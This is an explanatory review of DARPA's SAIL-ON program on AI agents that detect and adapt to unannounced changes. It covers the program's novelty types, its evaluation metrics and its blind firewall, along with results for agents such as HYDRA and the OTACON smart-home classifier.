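# DARPA's SAIL-ON program: results, later research and robustness to distribution shift

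## What SAIL-ON was and how it tested agents

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, ran the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) program from 2019 to 2023. Most AI systems work well under the conditions their designers had in mind, but often work badly once those conditions change. To address this weakness, DARPA paid some teams to build AI agents (programs that take in a situation and choose what to do) that could cope with changes nobody had told them about. It paid other teams to invent the changes and test the agents on them.

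Ted Senator, who managed the program, used chess to explain the problem in DARPA's launch announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). If the board grew in the middle of a game, rooks started to move like bishops, or the aim became to capture all the opponent's pawns, a person would notice and adjust, but a chess program would keep playing the old game until somebody retrained it. Senator wanted systems that could recognize that the world had changed, work out how, and adapt, which the program called detection, characterization and accommodation.

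DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), reviewed the existing methods and found them all inadequate. Expert systems, which run on hand-written rules, were brittle and expensive to update. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, had learned from a vast number of games with unchanging rules. Developers of self-driving cars handled surprises by retraining their systems on many more miles of driving. DARPA also objected that the people who built a method for handling novelty had usually made up the novelty used to test it.

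*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) outlines the program. Its co-authors include Senator and someone who worked on one of the agents, so it is an insiders' account. DARPA chose ten teams to design agents and six to design evaluations. The evaluation teams wrote novelty generators (software that injects changes into a task) for the video games Angry Birds, Minecraft and ViZDoom, for Monopoly, and for CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole balanced. Other generators covered image recognition and human activity recognition. There was also a separate military simulation.

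DARPA planned 42 months of work in three phases. The program held three major evaluations, each with more types of novelty and more domains than the one before. By the end, every agent had to face all eight types in three domains and in the military simulation. In the last phase, the agents also had to describe what had changed, in a language the agent and evaluation teams had agreed on.

### What counts as novelty

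DARPA defined novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". Holder and colleagues narrow this broad definition to sudden, unannounced changes that degrade the agent's performance and leave it little time or experience to recover. The change also has to last, or there would be nothing to adapt to.

In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), Kejriwal and Thomas, who built the Monopoly generator, give a good example of how the effect of a change depends much more on the assumption it affects than on its size. In Monopoly, a player may build houses only after acquiring every property of one color. The two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, make up the blue group. Painting only Boardwalk lime green puts each of them in its own group, so a player who buys either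 one can start building there. An agent that understands the game should take advantage of this. Painting both properties lime green is a bigger change, but it leaves the game the same as before.

Several older research fields study problems similar to novelty, and the differences matter for interpreting SAIL-ON's results. An anomaly is an odd item in otherwise normal data, such as a fraudulent card payment, and the world may be unchanged afterward. Concept drift is a change over time in the patterns a model has learned, and research on it typically deals with data streams that change gradually and more than once. Distribution shift is the broadest term, covering any difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. A SAIL-ON novelty is one kind of distribution shift, but many shifts are slow or harmless, or break no assumption.

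Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task most similar to what SAIL-ON's agents did, and the easiest to confuse with it. An OOD detector judges inputs one at a time, in any order, and only has to flag those that do not seem to come from the training distribution. Pinto, Renz and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* that SAIL-ON's agents see normal instances first and changed ones afterwards. The agent has to decide whether the world has changed, and keep performing its task meanwhile. In one of the program's chess examples, an opponent begins to take more time per move. The change is only apparent over a long run of moves, because any single slow move is ordinary.

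Kejriwal and Thomas describe the novelty they study as structural, meaning that a rule or an object is different and the observations are few and discrete. They contrast this with the statistical novelty that drift and anomaly researchers study. I would not rely too heavily on this distinction, and not everyone in the program did.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) also counts a change in the probabilities of familiar things as novelty, even if no new object appears.

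The program sorted novelties into eight types, according to which part of the world changes. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) lists the types and the phase in which each entered the program.

| Type | What changes | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things with no will of their own | 1 |
| Agents | Things that act with a purpose | 2 |
| Actions | How outside agents behave | 2 |
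| Relations | Static relationships between several things | 2 |
| Interactions | Behavior that affects several things | 2 |
| Environment | Conditions independent of any particular thing | 3 |
| Goals | What outside agents are trying to achieve | 3 |
| Events | Series of changes that do not come directly from an agent's deliberate action | 3 |

In chess, extra columns on the board would be an object novelty. If the agent lost one of its own pieces whenever it captured an opponent's, that would be an interaction novelty. If all pieces slid forward one square every three turns, that would be an environment novelty. Within each type, the change can be a new class of thing, a new attribute or a new representation. In Monopoly, an extra die would be a new class, a repainted property a new attribute, and a scrambled board a new representation.

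SAIL-ON's researchers called this list a hierarchy, but Chadwick and colleagues note that a higher level is not necessarily harder to detect or accommodate, and that some novelties fit several levels. According to Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, the teams graded difficulty separately, as easy, medium or hard. The list also changed over time. The level later called "environment" was still called "rules" in both of these 2023 papers.

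### Two theories of novelty

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change those structures, and the constraints on what can happen. Langley defines a novelty as a transformation of one or more of these elements. For example, an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters might stray into a new region and meet unfamiliar kelp that fouls its propellers (a new structure) or, near a volcanic vent, chemical reactions that degrade its batteries (a new process).

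Such a theory lets researchers describe and generate novelties without reference to any particular agent. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) developed a formal language for this, with logical tests for the eight types, in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*. They separate changes to how an environment works from changes to the process that produces its scenarios, including their starting positions.

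Boult and colleagues make novelty relative to experience instead. Let $E_t$ be all the world states an agent has been through up to time $t$, and let $D$ measure how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of the task. A state $w'$ is novel for that agent if

$$\min_{w \in E_t} D(w, w') > \delta$$

In words, every state in the agent's past differs from $w'$ by more than a threshold $\delta$. Boult and colleagues also apply this test to the agent's observations, because its sensors can miss changes in the world. They measure how much the novelty matters by regret, which is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action available.

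Their CartPole experiment shows why they wanted both measures. They took a near-optimal agent that chooses each push by simulating the physics, then changed the physics without letting it update its simulation. Changing gravity or the pole's length within a reasonable range did not affect the agent's performance, even though its simulation was now wrong. A steady sideways force on the cart did reduce performance, and the reduction grew as the force moved further from the value the agent assumed.

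A change that can be observed but does not affect performance on the task is a nuisance novelty, in the sense in which Chadwick and colleagues use the term. Their example is an agent whose world model caps missile range at 50 km and which then sees a missile fly 51 km. (Boult and colleagues define the term differently, by a mismatch between regret in the world and regret as judged from observations, and call a novelty with minimal regret "managed".)

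Boult and colleagues argue that any fixed set of worlds and transformations is itself a closed world, so a theory that generates novelties must leave some out. Molineaux and colleagues reply, in effect, that if novelty depends on experience, two agents with different histories never face the same novelty, and nobody can compare them fairly. In *Open Issues in Open World Learning* (2024), Scheirer, a co-author of the Boult framework, lists two open questions: whether the two views can be joined and whether the novelty hierarchy has any theoretical basis.

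### One trial from start to finish

Before a trial, the agent trains on normal instances of its task, such as single games of Monopoly or single levels of Angry Birds. The trial starts with more normal instances. The evaluators then introduce the novelty at a point the agent does not know and leave it in place until the end. The agent gets one attempt at each instance, in a fixed order, and may not go offline to retrain.

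In Pinto and colleagues' protocol, the agent reports its estimate of the probability that the world has changed after every instance. An estimate above a threshold set by the agent counts as a report of novelty. Evaluators also record the agent's task performance. They repeat the trial many times, resetting the agent after each run so that nothing carries over.

A baseline agent that is strong at the normal task but has no means of handling novelty goes through the same instances. Typically, both agents' performance drops when the novelty arrives. The baseline agent does not recover, while a successful SAIL-ON agent does and may even exceed its earlier performance. Sometimes an agent's performance barely drops because its method never depended on what changed. This resilience does not require the agent to detect the novelty.

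*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly trial as 100 games against three baseline opponents, with the novelty introduced in one game and kept for the rest. For Angry Birds, Pinto and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of 18 novelties, each with 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 changed ones.

Under the protocol, agents know that a change happens only once in a trial. This makes the task easier than in real life, where agents can't assume this.

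### The firewall and its price

DARPA put a firewall between the evaluation teams and the agent teams so that developers could not know which novelties their agents would meet. Kejriwal and Thomas compare this to a double-blind experiment. Scheirer explains that leaks are especially damaging here because the space of possible novelties is unbounded, and any hint about the test narrows it to something a designer can prepare for by hand.

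The firewall kept the agent teams from seeing the particular novelties, but they knew the general kinds. In its call for proposals, DARPA had the teams help revise the hierarchy and encouraged them to make and share novelty generators for practice. A designer could therefore know that an interaction novelty was coming in some domain without knowing what it would be. The novelties were "unforeseen" only in their details, though this is still a much stricter test than one in which researchers write the novelties themselves.

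Holder and colleagues concede that hiding the novelties, and the schemes for generating them, makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results, but they consider the separation essential. Readers outside the program therefore have to take more on trust than they would with an ordinary public benchmark.

### Scoring detection and reaction

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent detects novelty. Pinto and colleagues calculated it for their Angry Birds agents as the share of levels that an agent correctly labeled as before or after the change. One agent scored 0.16 on a novelty that it correctly detected in no trials, while another agent scored 0.14 on a different novelty that it correctly detected in 54% of trials.

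SAIL-ON's main detection metric is the fraction of correctly detected trials (CDT), in which the agent reports novelty after it is introduced and not before. FN-CDT measures the delay in correctly detected trials as the number of changed instances that pass before the agent reports the novelty. The false-positive score, FP, is the fraction of trials with even one premature report.

For reaction there are two formulas, which Holder and colleagues give as follows. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it:

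$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}}}$$

Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

$$\text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{agent, after}} + P_{\text{baseline, after}}}$$

In an invented example, the baseline wins 80% of its games before the novelty and 40% after it, while the SAIL-ON agent wins 60% after it. NRP is 60/80 = 0.75, so the agent performs at three quarters of the baseline's pre-novelty level. PTI is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.60, and a PTI above 0.5 means the agent beats the baseline after the novelty. Evaluators computed both measures over all the instances after the novelty and over the first 10% of them. They also computed PTI over the last 10%, to see how well the agent performed by the end.

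(Pinto and colleagues, writing earlier, define NRP with a sum in the denominator, as in PTI. The invented case would then score 60/(80 + 60), or about 0.43, so NRP figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

Either measure can mislead when read alone. Some novelties make a task easier and others make it nearly impossible, so NRP can rise or fall regardless of how good the agent is. PTI corrects for this, but it can be high even when every agent performs badly. On one very harsh Angry Birds novelty, an agent in Pinto and colleagues' experiment scored 0.12 on their version of NRP, meaning it achieved about a seventh of the baseline's performance before the novelty. The same agent scored 0.74 on their equivalent of PTI, which compared it with the baseline over the last ten levels.

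The agent did no better in the last ten levels than in the first ten, and it took about eight levels on average to report the novelty. If it had changed its play usefully after reporting the novelty, it should have done better in the later levels. Pinto and colleagues interpret the 0.74 as adaptation, but the agent may have been more resilient than the baseline from the start.

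## Blind trials with agents that act in games and simulations

SAIL-ON's teams built several agents for games and simulations, including HYDRA, OpenMIND, Coltrane and an architecture by Goel and colleagues. These four plan with an explicit model of their environment and respond to novelty by changing the model, the plan or the goal.

DARPA's evaluators ran blind trials, but much of the published evidence comes from experiments that the agent teams ran themselves. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) tested how well HYDRA adapted to published novelties that they expected it to handle. Their results show how well the method works on changes that suit it, but not how often it would work on changes the team had never seen.

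### How HYDRA repairs its model

HYDRA's designers write a model of each game in PDDL+, a language for describing planning problems. The model covers the agent's actions and changes that happen without them. In Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds, a bird's flight is a continuous process and its collision with a block is an event. The model has a separate entry for each, with its own numerical values.

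In each episode, HYDRA turns its observations into a starting state, and a planner searches for actions that lead to the goal. HYDRA carries out the plan and records the states that follow. It then simulates the same plan in its model, which gives the states that should have followed, and scores the gap between the two:

$$C = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_i \gamma^i \,\lVert s_i^{\text{observed}} - s_i^{\text{expected}} \rVert$$

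Here $|\tau|$ is the length of the recorded run, the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two states, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Later states count for less because $\gamma^i$ shrinks as $i$ grows. Without this discount, the small sensing and rounding errors that build up over a run would dominate the score.

If $C$ exceeds a threshold, HYDRA treats its model as out of date. In CartPole++, a three-dimensional CartPole where the agent can push the cart in four directions, the model is almost exact, so the threshold is only 0.009. The other two games use adapted scores. In Science Birds, the score adds 50 for each mismatch between the pigs predicted to die and those that did, plus the error in the bird's predicted maximum height, and the threshold is 10. In PogoStick, a Minecraft task where the agent must craft a pogo stick, the score mainly counts missing or surplus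 objects, and the threshold is 2.

HYDRA then searches for a repair. The designers list the variables it may alter and set a step size for each. Starting from the unchanged model, the search tries single steps up or down, simulates the old plan again under each altered model, and recalculates $C$. It continues from the altered models, favoring those with a low $C$ and few steps, and stops once $C$ is below the threshold. A faster version alters only one variable per repair, on the assumption that each novelty has a single cause.

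### A cart ten times heavier

In one CartPole++ experiment, Mohan and colleagues gave the agents seven normal episodes and then made the cart ten times heavier for the remaining 23. HYDRA's model still had the old mass, so the cart and pole did not move as predicted and $C$ rose above 0.009. The cart's mass in the model and the search's step size were both 1, so the search could reach the true mass of 10 in nine steps. One repair that Mohan and colleagues report added 9 to the cart's mass, left the other variables unchanged, and brought $C$ down to 0.0068. The one-variable search took 1.34 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the full search.

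Over ten trials, HYDRA's performance fell to about 40% of the maximum when the cart became heavier, and returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes. The same planner without repair did not recover. Mohan and colleagues also tested a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward. Its performance fell to about 20% and reached only about 40% after 300 more episodes of learning.

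This comparison heavily favors HYDRA, which started with the right equations and had to correct only one number. The DQN had no equations and had to relearn how to act. Mohan and colleagues see this as the main advantage of explicit models, but that advantage depends on someone having written the right equations beforehand.

Recovery was slower in Science Birds, where HYDRA's model is much less accurate. After an increase in gravity, HYDRA took until the 28th of 30 episodes to regain its earlier performance, and the time it needed to find a useful repair varied a lot across the five trials. In PogoStick, the novelty could help the agent because each tree yielded more wood. HYDRA updated its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000.

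HYDRA was also resilient. When Mohan and colleagues roughly doubled gravity in CartPole++, HYDRA's performance barely changed and it attempted no repair. At about four times normal gravity, it did slightly worse and attempted a single repair in 30% of trials. At about eight times normal gravity, balancing the pole was impossible, but HYDRA kept searching for a repair.

HYDRA detected some novelties much better than others. In Science Birds, it also has a monitor that uses a neural network to predict the reward for each shot and flags large prediction errors. Mohan and colleagues tested this monitor on nine novelties. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect) was 0.91 when gravity stopped acting on the birds, between 0.76 and 0.87 for three other novelties, and only 0.53 to 0.55 for the remaining five, which included a storm that pushed the birds around. Another monitor, which looks for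 unfamiliar objects, mistook a new orange bird for a familiar red one, though HYDRA could still play that level.

### Three other designs

The agent in *OpenMIND*, by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, relies on simple rules that apply in any game. For example, if it keeps failing to break a particular block, it stops trying. If an unfamiliar object is in the way, it tries to remove it. If there are no pigs left to shoot but the game hasn't ended, it shoots at anything. In one Minecraft novelty, an axe reduced the effort of chopping wood, but making one took more effort than it could save in a game. The right response was to use an axe if the agent already had one and to ignore the recipe otherwise.

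The games' developers evaluated OpenMIND on novelties that its designers had not seen. Musliner and colleagues report that results generally improved from the 12-month evaluation to the 18-month evaluation. They conclude that very general strategies can work without any explanation of what has changed.

Coltrane goes further than HYDRA in explaining the change. In *Coltrane* (2025), Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues describe an agent whose model of the game is an ordinary computer program. When the game stops behaving as the program predicts, Coltrane looks for small edits to the program that would account for the new observations, a technique called probabilistic program synthesis. It then uses the edited program to plan by sampling many possible continuations of the game, and adjusts the rules of thumb that guide this search. Loyall and colleagues tested Coltrane on Monopoly and ViZDoom, a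 first-person shooter. They report that its performance returned to the level before the novelty, and sometimes exceeded it, both in an external evaluation and in their own demonstrations.

Goel and colleagues (2024) built a neurosymbolic architecture, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. When events violate the planner's expectations, the agent uses reinforcement learning, computer vision and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Holder and colleagues say that extensive tests in a Minecraft-like game showed the strengths of this approach, but they give no figures.

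### Aircraft, a radar station and missiles

The military simulation was a harder test for HYDRA because it was noisy and several aircraft acted at once. In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2023), Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues had the agent send aircraft to destroy an enemy radar station while avoiding surface-to-air missiles. Each campaign lasted 20 battles. They randomly chose the novelty, its strength and the battle in which to introduce it. HYDRA compared only the expected and observed outcomes of each battle, because the simulator's timing was too irregular to match up the states in between.

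The table gives the results after the novelty in the more realistic of two simulators.

| Novelty | Target destroyed: baseline | Target destroyed: HYDRA | Aircraft surviving: baseline | Aircraft surviving: HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near the target | 0% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Longer enemy missile range | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Tougher enemy target | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

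The 5% in the first row is a good result, because the designers wanted HYDRA to call off the mission if an attack would hit a protected site. HYDRA hit one in 5% of cases, compared with 100% for the baseline. The second row is less impressive, because HYDRA saved most of the aircraft from the longer-range missiles but rarely completed the mission.

HYDRA also did worse than the baseline before some of the novelties were introduced. It destroyed the target 78% of the time in the missile-range campaigns and 83% in the tougher-target ones, while the baseline always succeeded. Its false-positive rates there were 22% and 17%. Chao and colleagues explain that HYDRA's model did not yet capture all of the simulator's randomness. However, they describe the baseline inconsistently. In one place it is the simulator's own mission planner, in which case the table doesn't isolate the effect of repair.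 In another it is HYDRA without detection and repair, which would make the gap before the novelty hard to explain.

In the simpler simulator, HYDRA destroyed the target 85% to 100% of the time after every novelty except the protected site. Chao and colleagues give no baseline figures for these tests.

### How unanticipated were the changes?

HYDRA's designers set its thresholds by hand, partly by measuring how far predictions and observations differ in normal play. These thresholds contain little information about the novelties. The list of variables that HYDRA may alter is a bigger concern. For Science Birds, the list contains only gravity, the birds' speed and the pigs' toughness, so HYDRA can infer that gravity has increased but can't add wind to its model to account for a storm.

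In the military simulation, the designers let HYDRA alter weather zones, no-fly zones, the presence of a protected site near a target, the range of enemy missiles and the toughness of enemy units. Four of these five exactly match the four novelties in the table. Four of the paper's authors had also co-written Chadwick and colleagues' catalogue of military novelties. HYDRA had no information about which change was coming or when, but its designers had a good idea of what kinds of change to expect. These results are therefore much weaker evidence of how HYDRA handles unforeseen novelty than a trial behind the firewall would be.

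One result from the simpler simulator suggests the opposite. HYDRA had no variable for a change in the enemy's air patrols or for the arrival of advanced enemy jets. When it lost aircraft to them, it wrongly inferred that the enemy's missiles had a longer range. Its new route stayed far from the missiles and, by luck, often avoided the jets too. The aircraft then destroyed the target every time, although only half of them survived. A repair can sometimes help with a change that nobody listed, if a mistaken explanation happens to lead to useful behavior.

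Two of HYDRA's designers have since worked on a method that can learn more complex changes. The workshop paper *Adapting to Novelties in Numeric Planning* (Aharoni, Benyamin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search over listed variables with regression, which fits a formula to data. Suppose an action used to add 1 to a quantity $x_1$ and now adds $1 + x_2$, where $x_2$ is another quantity in the game. Changing the constant 1 to another constant would not capture this. The new method collects examples of the action's results and fits several formulas to them, from simple ones that use only the affected quantity to ones with squares and products of every quantity. It keeps the formula that fits best and chooses the simpler one in a tie.

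Aharoni and colleagues tested the method on 36 novelties across four planning problems. It learned 27 of them, usually within 11 practice problems. A version that used only the affected quantities learned 11 novelties. The agent often solved problems before it had learned the change correctly, because a partial repair was enough.

This partly answers the objection, since the designers no longer have to guess which number will change or by how much. They still have to assume that the change lies in the numerical effects of actions the agent already knows, that the agent can see everything, and that chance plays no role. The method could not handle a new type of object or a new condition for using an action. The team also wrote the novelties themselves, a practice that SAIL-ON's firewall was meant to end.

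### People and agents in Angry Birds

Unlike these experiments, *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared agents with people. It used tasks based on Angry Birds, combining eight novelties, one for each of SAIL-ON's types, with five physical situations: applying one force, applying several forces, and making objects roll, fall or slide. It paired each of the resulting 40 kinds of changed task with a normal version.

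They designed each pair so that the old solution would fail on the changed task and no solution could bypass the novelty. This design makes detection trivial, since the agent only has to notice that its usual shot no longer works, but it separates adaptation from resilience better than an ordinary trial does.

Gamage and colleagues tested 11 agents, including hand-written strategies, learning agents, agents designed to adapt and one that played at random. People did far better than all of them. Some agents that were good at the normal tasks did much worse on the changed ones, and those that could adapt usually did so more slowly than people. The comparison dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to the abilities of current systems.

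### The program's lessons

Holder and colleagues draw several lessons from SAIL-ON's three major evaluations. They don't fully review the results, so readers can't use the article to check the lessons against program-wide scores.

An agent's performance after a novelty did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the novelty. Some agents coped through resilience alone, and the best way to handle novelty could be a mix of resilience and adaptation. HYDRA's results fit this, since it kept playing with an orange bird it had not recognized as new and did not need to adapt when gravity was doubled. Holder and colleagues conclude that designers have to decide how to divide an agent's effort between looking for novelty and dealing with it.

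The detection scores need careful interpretation because, as Musliner and colleagues concluded, false alarms can raise the share of correctly detected trials (CDT) when an evaluation contains a lot of novelty. OpenMIND's team had a detector in Science Birds that raised alarms semi-randomly. When they removed it, the false-positive rate and the CDT score both fell.

For example, suppose that a trial has 10 normal levels followed by 100 changed ones, and that a detector raises an alarm on a random 2% of levels, regardless of what happens in the game. It would raise no alarm during the normal levels in 82% of trials, and in most of these it would then raise at least one during the changed levels. Its CDT score would be about 71%, even though it had detected nothing. Only its false-positive score of 18% would indicate the problem, so a CDT score means little without the false-positive score.

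Characterizing novelty did not significantly improve adaptation, although the agent teams developed methods for it. Scheirer argued in 2024 that agents do need to characterize novelty, because detecting it is not useful in itself. In Scheirer's view, an agent also has to separate nuisance novelties from changes that require a response, and to do this it has to characterize the novelty and estimate the regret.

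Scheirer supports this with an argument and no experiment. Holder and colleagues can draw on the program's evaluations, but they publish no figures on this point. The agents' own results mostly favor Holder and colleagues. OpenMIND's rules worked without explanations, and HYDRA reached the target in the military simulation with a wrong one. In an earlier test of HYDRA's repair method on ordinary CartPole, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, changed two variables at once. The agent recovered in about 20 episodes, yet both of the repairs they print alter only one variable. (These may be intermediate repairs, since the agent sometimes needed several.)

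However, HYDRA recovered from the heavier cart because it worked out that the cart was heavier, which is a kind of characterization. The disagreement may be partly about what "characterization" covers. SAIL-ON's agents had to describe novelties by type, but knowing that a change belongs to the "interaction" type is of little use to an agent choosing its next move, compared with a corrected value for the cart's mass.

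Scheirer's point about nuisance novelty also remains open. HYDRA ignored the doubled gravity without characterizing it, because its predictions were still accurate enough. But HYDRA triggers repairs based on prediction error rather than harm, so a large, harmless change could still cause an unnecessary repair. Neither Scheirer nor Holder and colleagues report a direct test, which would mix harmless and harmful changes and compare agents with and without characterization.

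## Trials with systems that classify, and their link to out-of-distribution detection

The agents that played games could act on their world to learn about a change. HYDRA carried out a plan and compared the result with its prediction, and OpenMIND tried to remove objects it did not recognize. A system that only classifies cannot learn this way, because the labels it returns have no effect on the inputs it receives next. It may be able to detect from its inputs that something has changed, but it cannot learn from them which labels are now correct. Somebody outside the system has to supply those labels before it can adapt.

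SAIL-ON's smart-home trials, which Holder, Eaves and colleagues report in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, tested a classifier that identifies a resident's activity from sensor readings of motion, doors opening, light and temperature. It chooses among 11 activities, such as cooking, sleeping and taking medicine. The classifier is a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

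### How OTACON works

OTACON is an add-on for an existing classifier. Before a trial, it fits a probability model to normal sensor data. The model groups measurements that vary together and records that resemble each other, and the number of groups can grow with the data. During the trial, OTACON computes the surprisal of each new record $x$ under this model, $\hat{A}$:

$$s(x) = -\log p(x \mid \hat{A})$$

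The less likely a record is, the higher its surprisal. In an invented example, a record with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. A single record at 6.9 may only mean that the resident was awake at 3 a.m. If surprisal stays high for days, something in the home has probably changed.

OTACON therefore passes the surprisals to a change-point detector, which checks for a lasting shift in their distribution and estimates when it began. If the classifier's performance has fallen, OTACON then replaces old training data with data from after that point and retrains the classifier at intervals. This condition is meant to prevent retraining in response to nuisance novelties. Early versions that retrained only on new data performed poorly and adapted slowly. The team fixed this by storing the training data in a queue, which presumably keeps some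 old examples until enough new ones arrive.

### Eight changes in four homes

Holder and colleagues ran 90 trials for each of SAIL-ON's eight novelty types, 30 at each of three levels of difficulty. Each trial lasted 200 simulated days, and the novelty began on a random day between the 30th and the 50th. OTACON's developers did not learn what the novelties were until after the evaluation, so these results are better evidence about unforeseen changes than HYDRA's own experiments are.

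OTACON had access to its running accuracy throughout, but it received correct labels only after it reported a novelty, and then for only half of its predictions. In the table, the delay is calculated only from correctly detected trials, and the first NRP column covers the first 10% of days after the change.

| Type | Change in the home | CDT | False positives | Delay (days) | NRP at first | NRP overall |
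|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Extra sensors start working | 0.167 | 0% | 103 | 1.032 | 1.037 |
| 2. Agents | Resident's routine jumps ahead by months | 0.944 | 3% | 14 | 0.823 | 0.938 |
| 3. Actions | Another resident's data mixed in | 0.900 | 2% | 7 | 0.787 | 1.177 |
| 4. Relations | One room's sensors stop working | 0.167 | 1% | 95 | 1.041 | 1.045 |
| 5. Interactions | Visitors | 0.911 | 9% | 1 | 0.809 | 0.915 |
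| 6. Environment | Cold sets off motion sensors at random | 0.567 | 11% | 37 | 0.982 | 1.158 |
| 7. Goals | Resident pretends to go out | 0.867 | 0% | 19 | 0.911 | 1.108 |
| 8. Events | Daily activities speed up | 0.222 | 0% | 48 | 1.026 | 1.058 |

A system can miss a change without losing accuracy. OTACON correctly detected the extra sensors in only 15 of 90 trials, but this did no harm because the classifier had never learned to use those sensors. OTACON only missed a chance to improve by learning to use them. With the other resident's data, accuracy was at first only 79% of the baseline's earlier level. OTACON detected this change in 90% of trials, usually within about a week, and its accuracy recovered.

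An NRP above 1 does not prove that OTACON improved on its own earlier performance. The team had tuned OTACON's classifier more than the baseline's, so OTACON was often ahead before anything changed. Some novelties also made the task easier. PTI is more informative because it compares the two systems after the change. With the other resident, PTI rose from 0.520 in the first 10% of changed days to 0.615 in the last 10%, while with the extra sensors it stayed at about 0.505. Better tuning would help OTACON in both periods, so the rise probably comes from retraining. However, the baseline never retrains, which makes it easier to outperform.

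For a harder comparison, Holder and colleagues ran IDEAL, a method that retrains every day and receives labels from the start. OTACON roughly matched IDEAL on most types, did slightly worse on types 4, 6 and 8, and did better with the other resident, where the team suspects that IDEAL overfitted to one of the two people.

A simpler explanation may be that IDEAL keeps old data for too long. It starts with about 50,000 examples, keeps the latest 100,000, and gains roughly 500 a day in a busy home. It would therefore take about 100 days to start dropping examples from before the change, so its results are not a true upper limit on adaptation.

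IDEAL also shows that a classifier can recover without detecting a novelty, as long as it keeps receiving labels. OTACON's detector adds a signal for when to start requesting them. This signal was essential under the trials' rules, because OTACON received no correct labels unless it reported a novelty. In about a third of the trials with cold weather, it never reported one and so could not retrain. Across SAIL-ON as a whole, by contrast, performance after a novelty did not depend directly on accurate detection.

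### Ordinary drift detectors

Holder and colleagues also compared OTACON with two standard ways of detecting drift. The Drift Detection Method tracks the classifier's errors and raises an alarm when they rise several standard deviations above normal. The other method uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare old and recent values of each feature by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With their default settings, both raised alarms far too early, because accuracy and sensor readings vary a lot even in normal life. After the team tuned both methods, the Drift Detection Method still raised false alarms in 76% to 100% of trials, while OTACON's highest rate was 11%.

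The Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector did much better on some types. In cold weather, it beat OTACON on every detection measure, with a CDT of 0.900 against 0.567, slightly fewer false positives and a delay of 30 days instead of 37. Random alarms at a steady rate that produced 9% false positives before the change would give a CDT of only about 0.28, so they can't explain this result. The detector also came close to OTACON's CDT with the other resident and with visitors, although it took 16 days to detect visitors and OTACON took one.

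On the other five types, it raised false alarms in 63% to 88% of trials. Its CDT was still higher than OTACON's on three of them (types 1, 4 and 8), but this is little evidence of better detection. On all five types, its CDT and false-positive rate add up to 1, so it raised an alarm at some point in every trial, as would a detector that fired at random often enough.

Its false alarms seem to depend on the home. All three of its good results come from homes 1 and 2, which share a floor plan, and all five bad ones come from homes 3 and 4. A false alarm comes before the novelty, so the novelty can't have caused it. Either sensor readings vary more in homes 3 and 4, or the tuned settings happened to suit the other two. Each novelty type appeared in only one or two homes, so the trials can't fully separate the effect of the novelty from that of the home. The data are also partly synthetic, because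 software trained on real recordings generated the extra days needed to fill the trials. Day-to-day variation, which matters for false alarms, may therefore differ from that in a real home.

None of the eight novelties was a new activity, because the team had no real data on one. Research on images and video concentrates on this kind of change. For instance, *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* sets up a test in which new activities appear in videos over time, alongside blur and noise that a classifier should tolerate.

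### Missing familiar features

In image research, detecting new classes while still classifying the known ones is called open-set recognition, and it overlaps heavily with OOD detection. One simple and effective method uses a quantity that every neural classifier already computes. The network turns an image into a list of features $z_j$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. It then gives each known class $k$ a score, called a logit, by adding up the features with learned weights $w_{jk}$:

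$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk} z_j$$

The max-logit method takes the largest of these scores and treats the image as new if that score is low. The largest logit keeps information that the network's probabilities lose. For example, a network trained on two classes might give one image logits of 10 and 4, and another 5 and −1. Probabilities depend only on the gap between logits, so the network assigns the top class a probability of 99.8% both times. But the max logit falls from 10 to 5, which suggests that the second image matches much less of what the network has learned.

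*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), a DARPA-funded study, proposed that this works because the network responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In one test with six known and four new classes, images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images of new classes about six.

They also blurred the main object in each image to find which features depended on it. Weaker activation of those features accounted for nearly all the variation in how new an image appeared.

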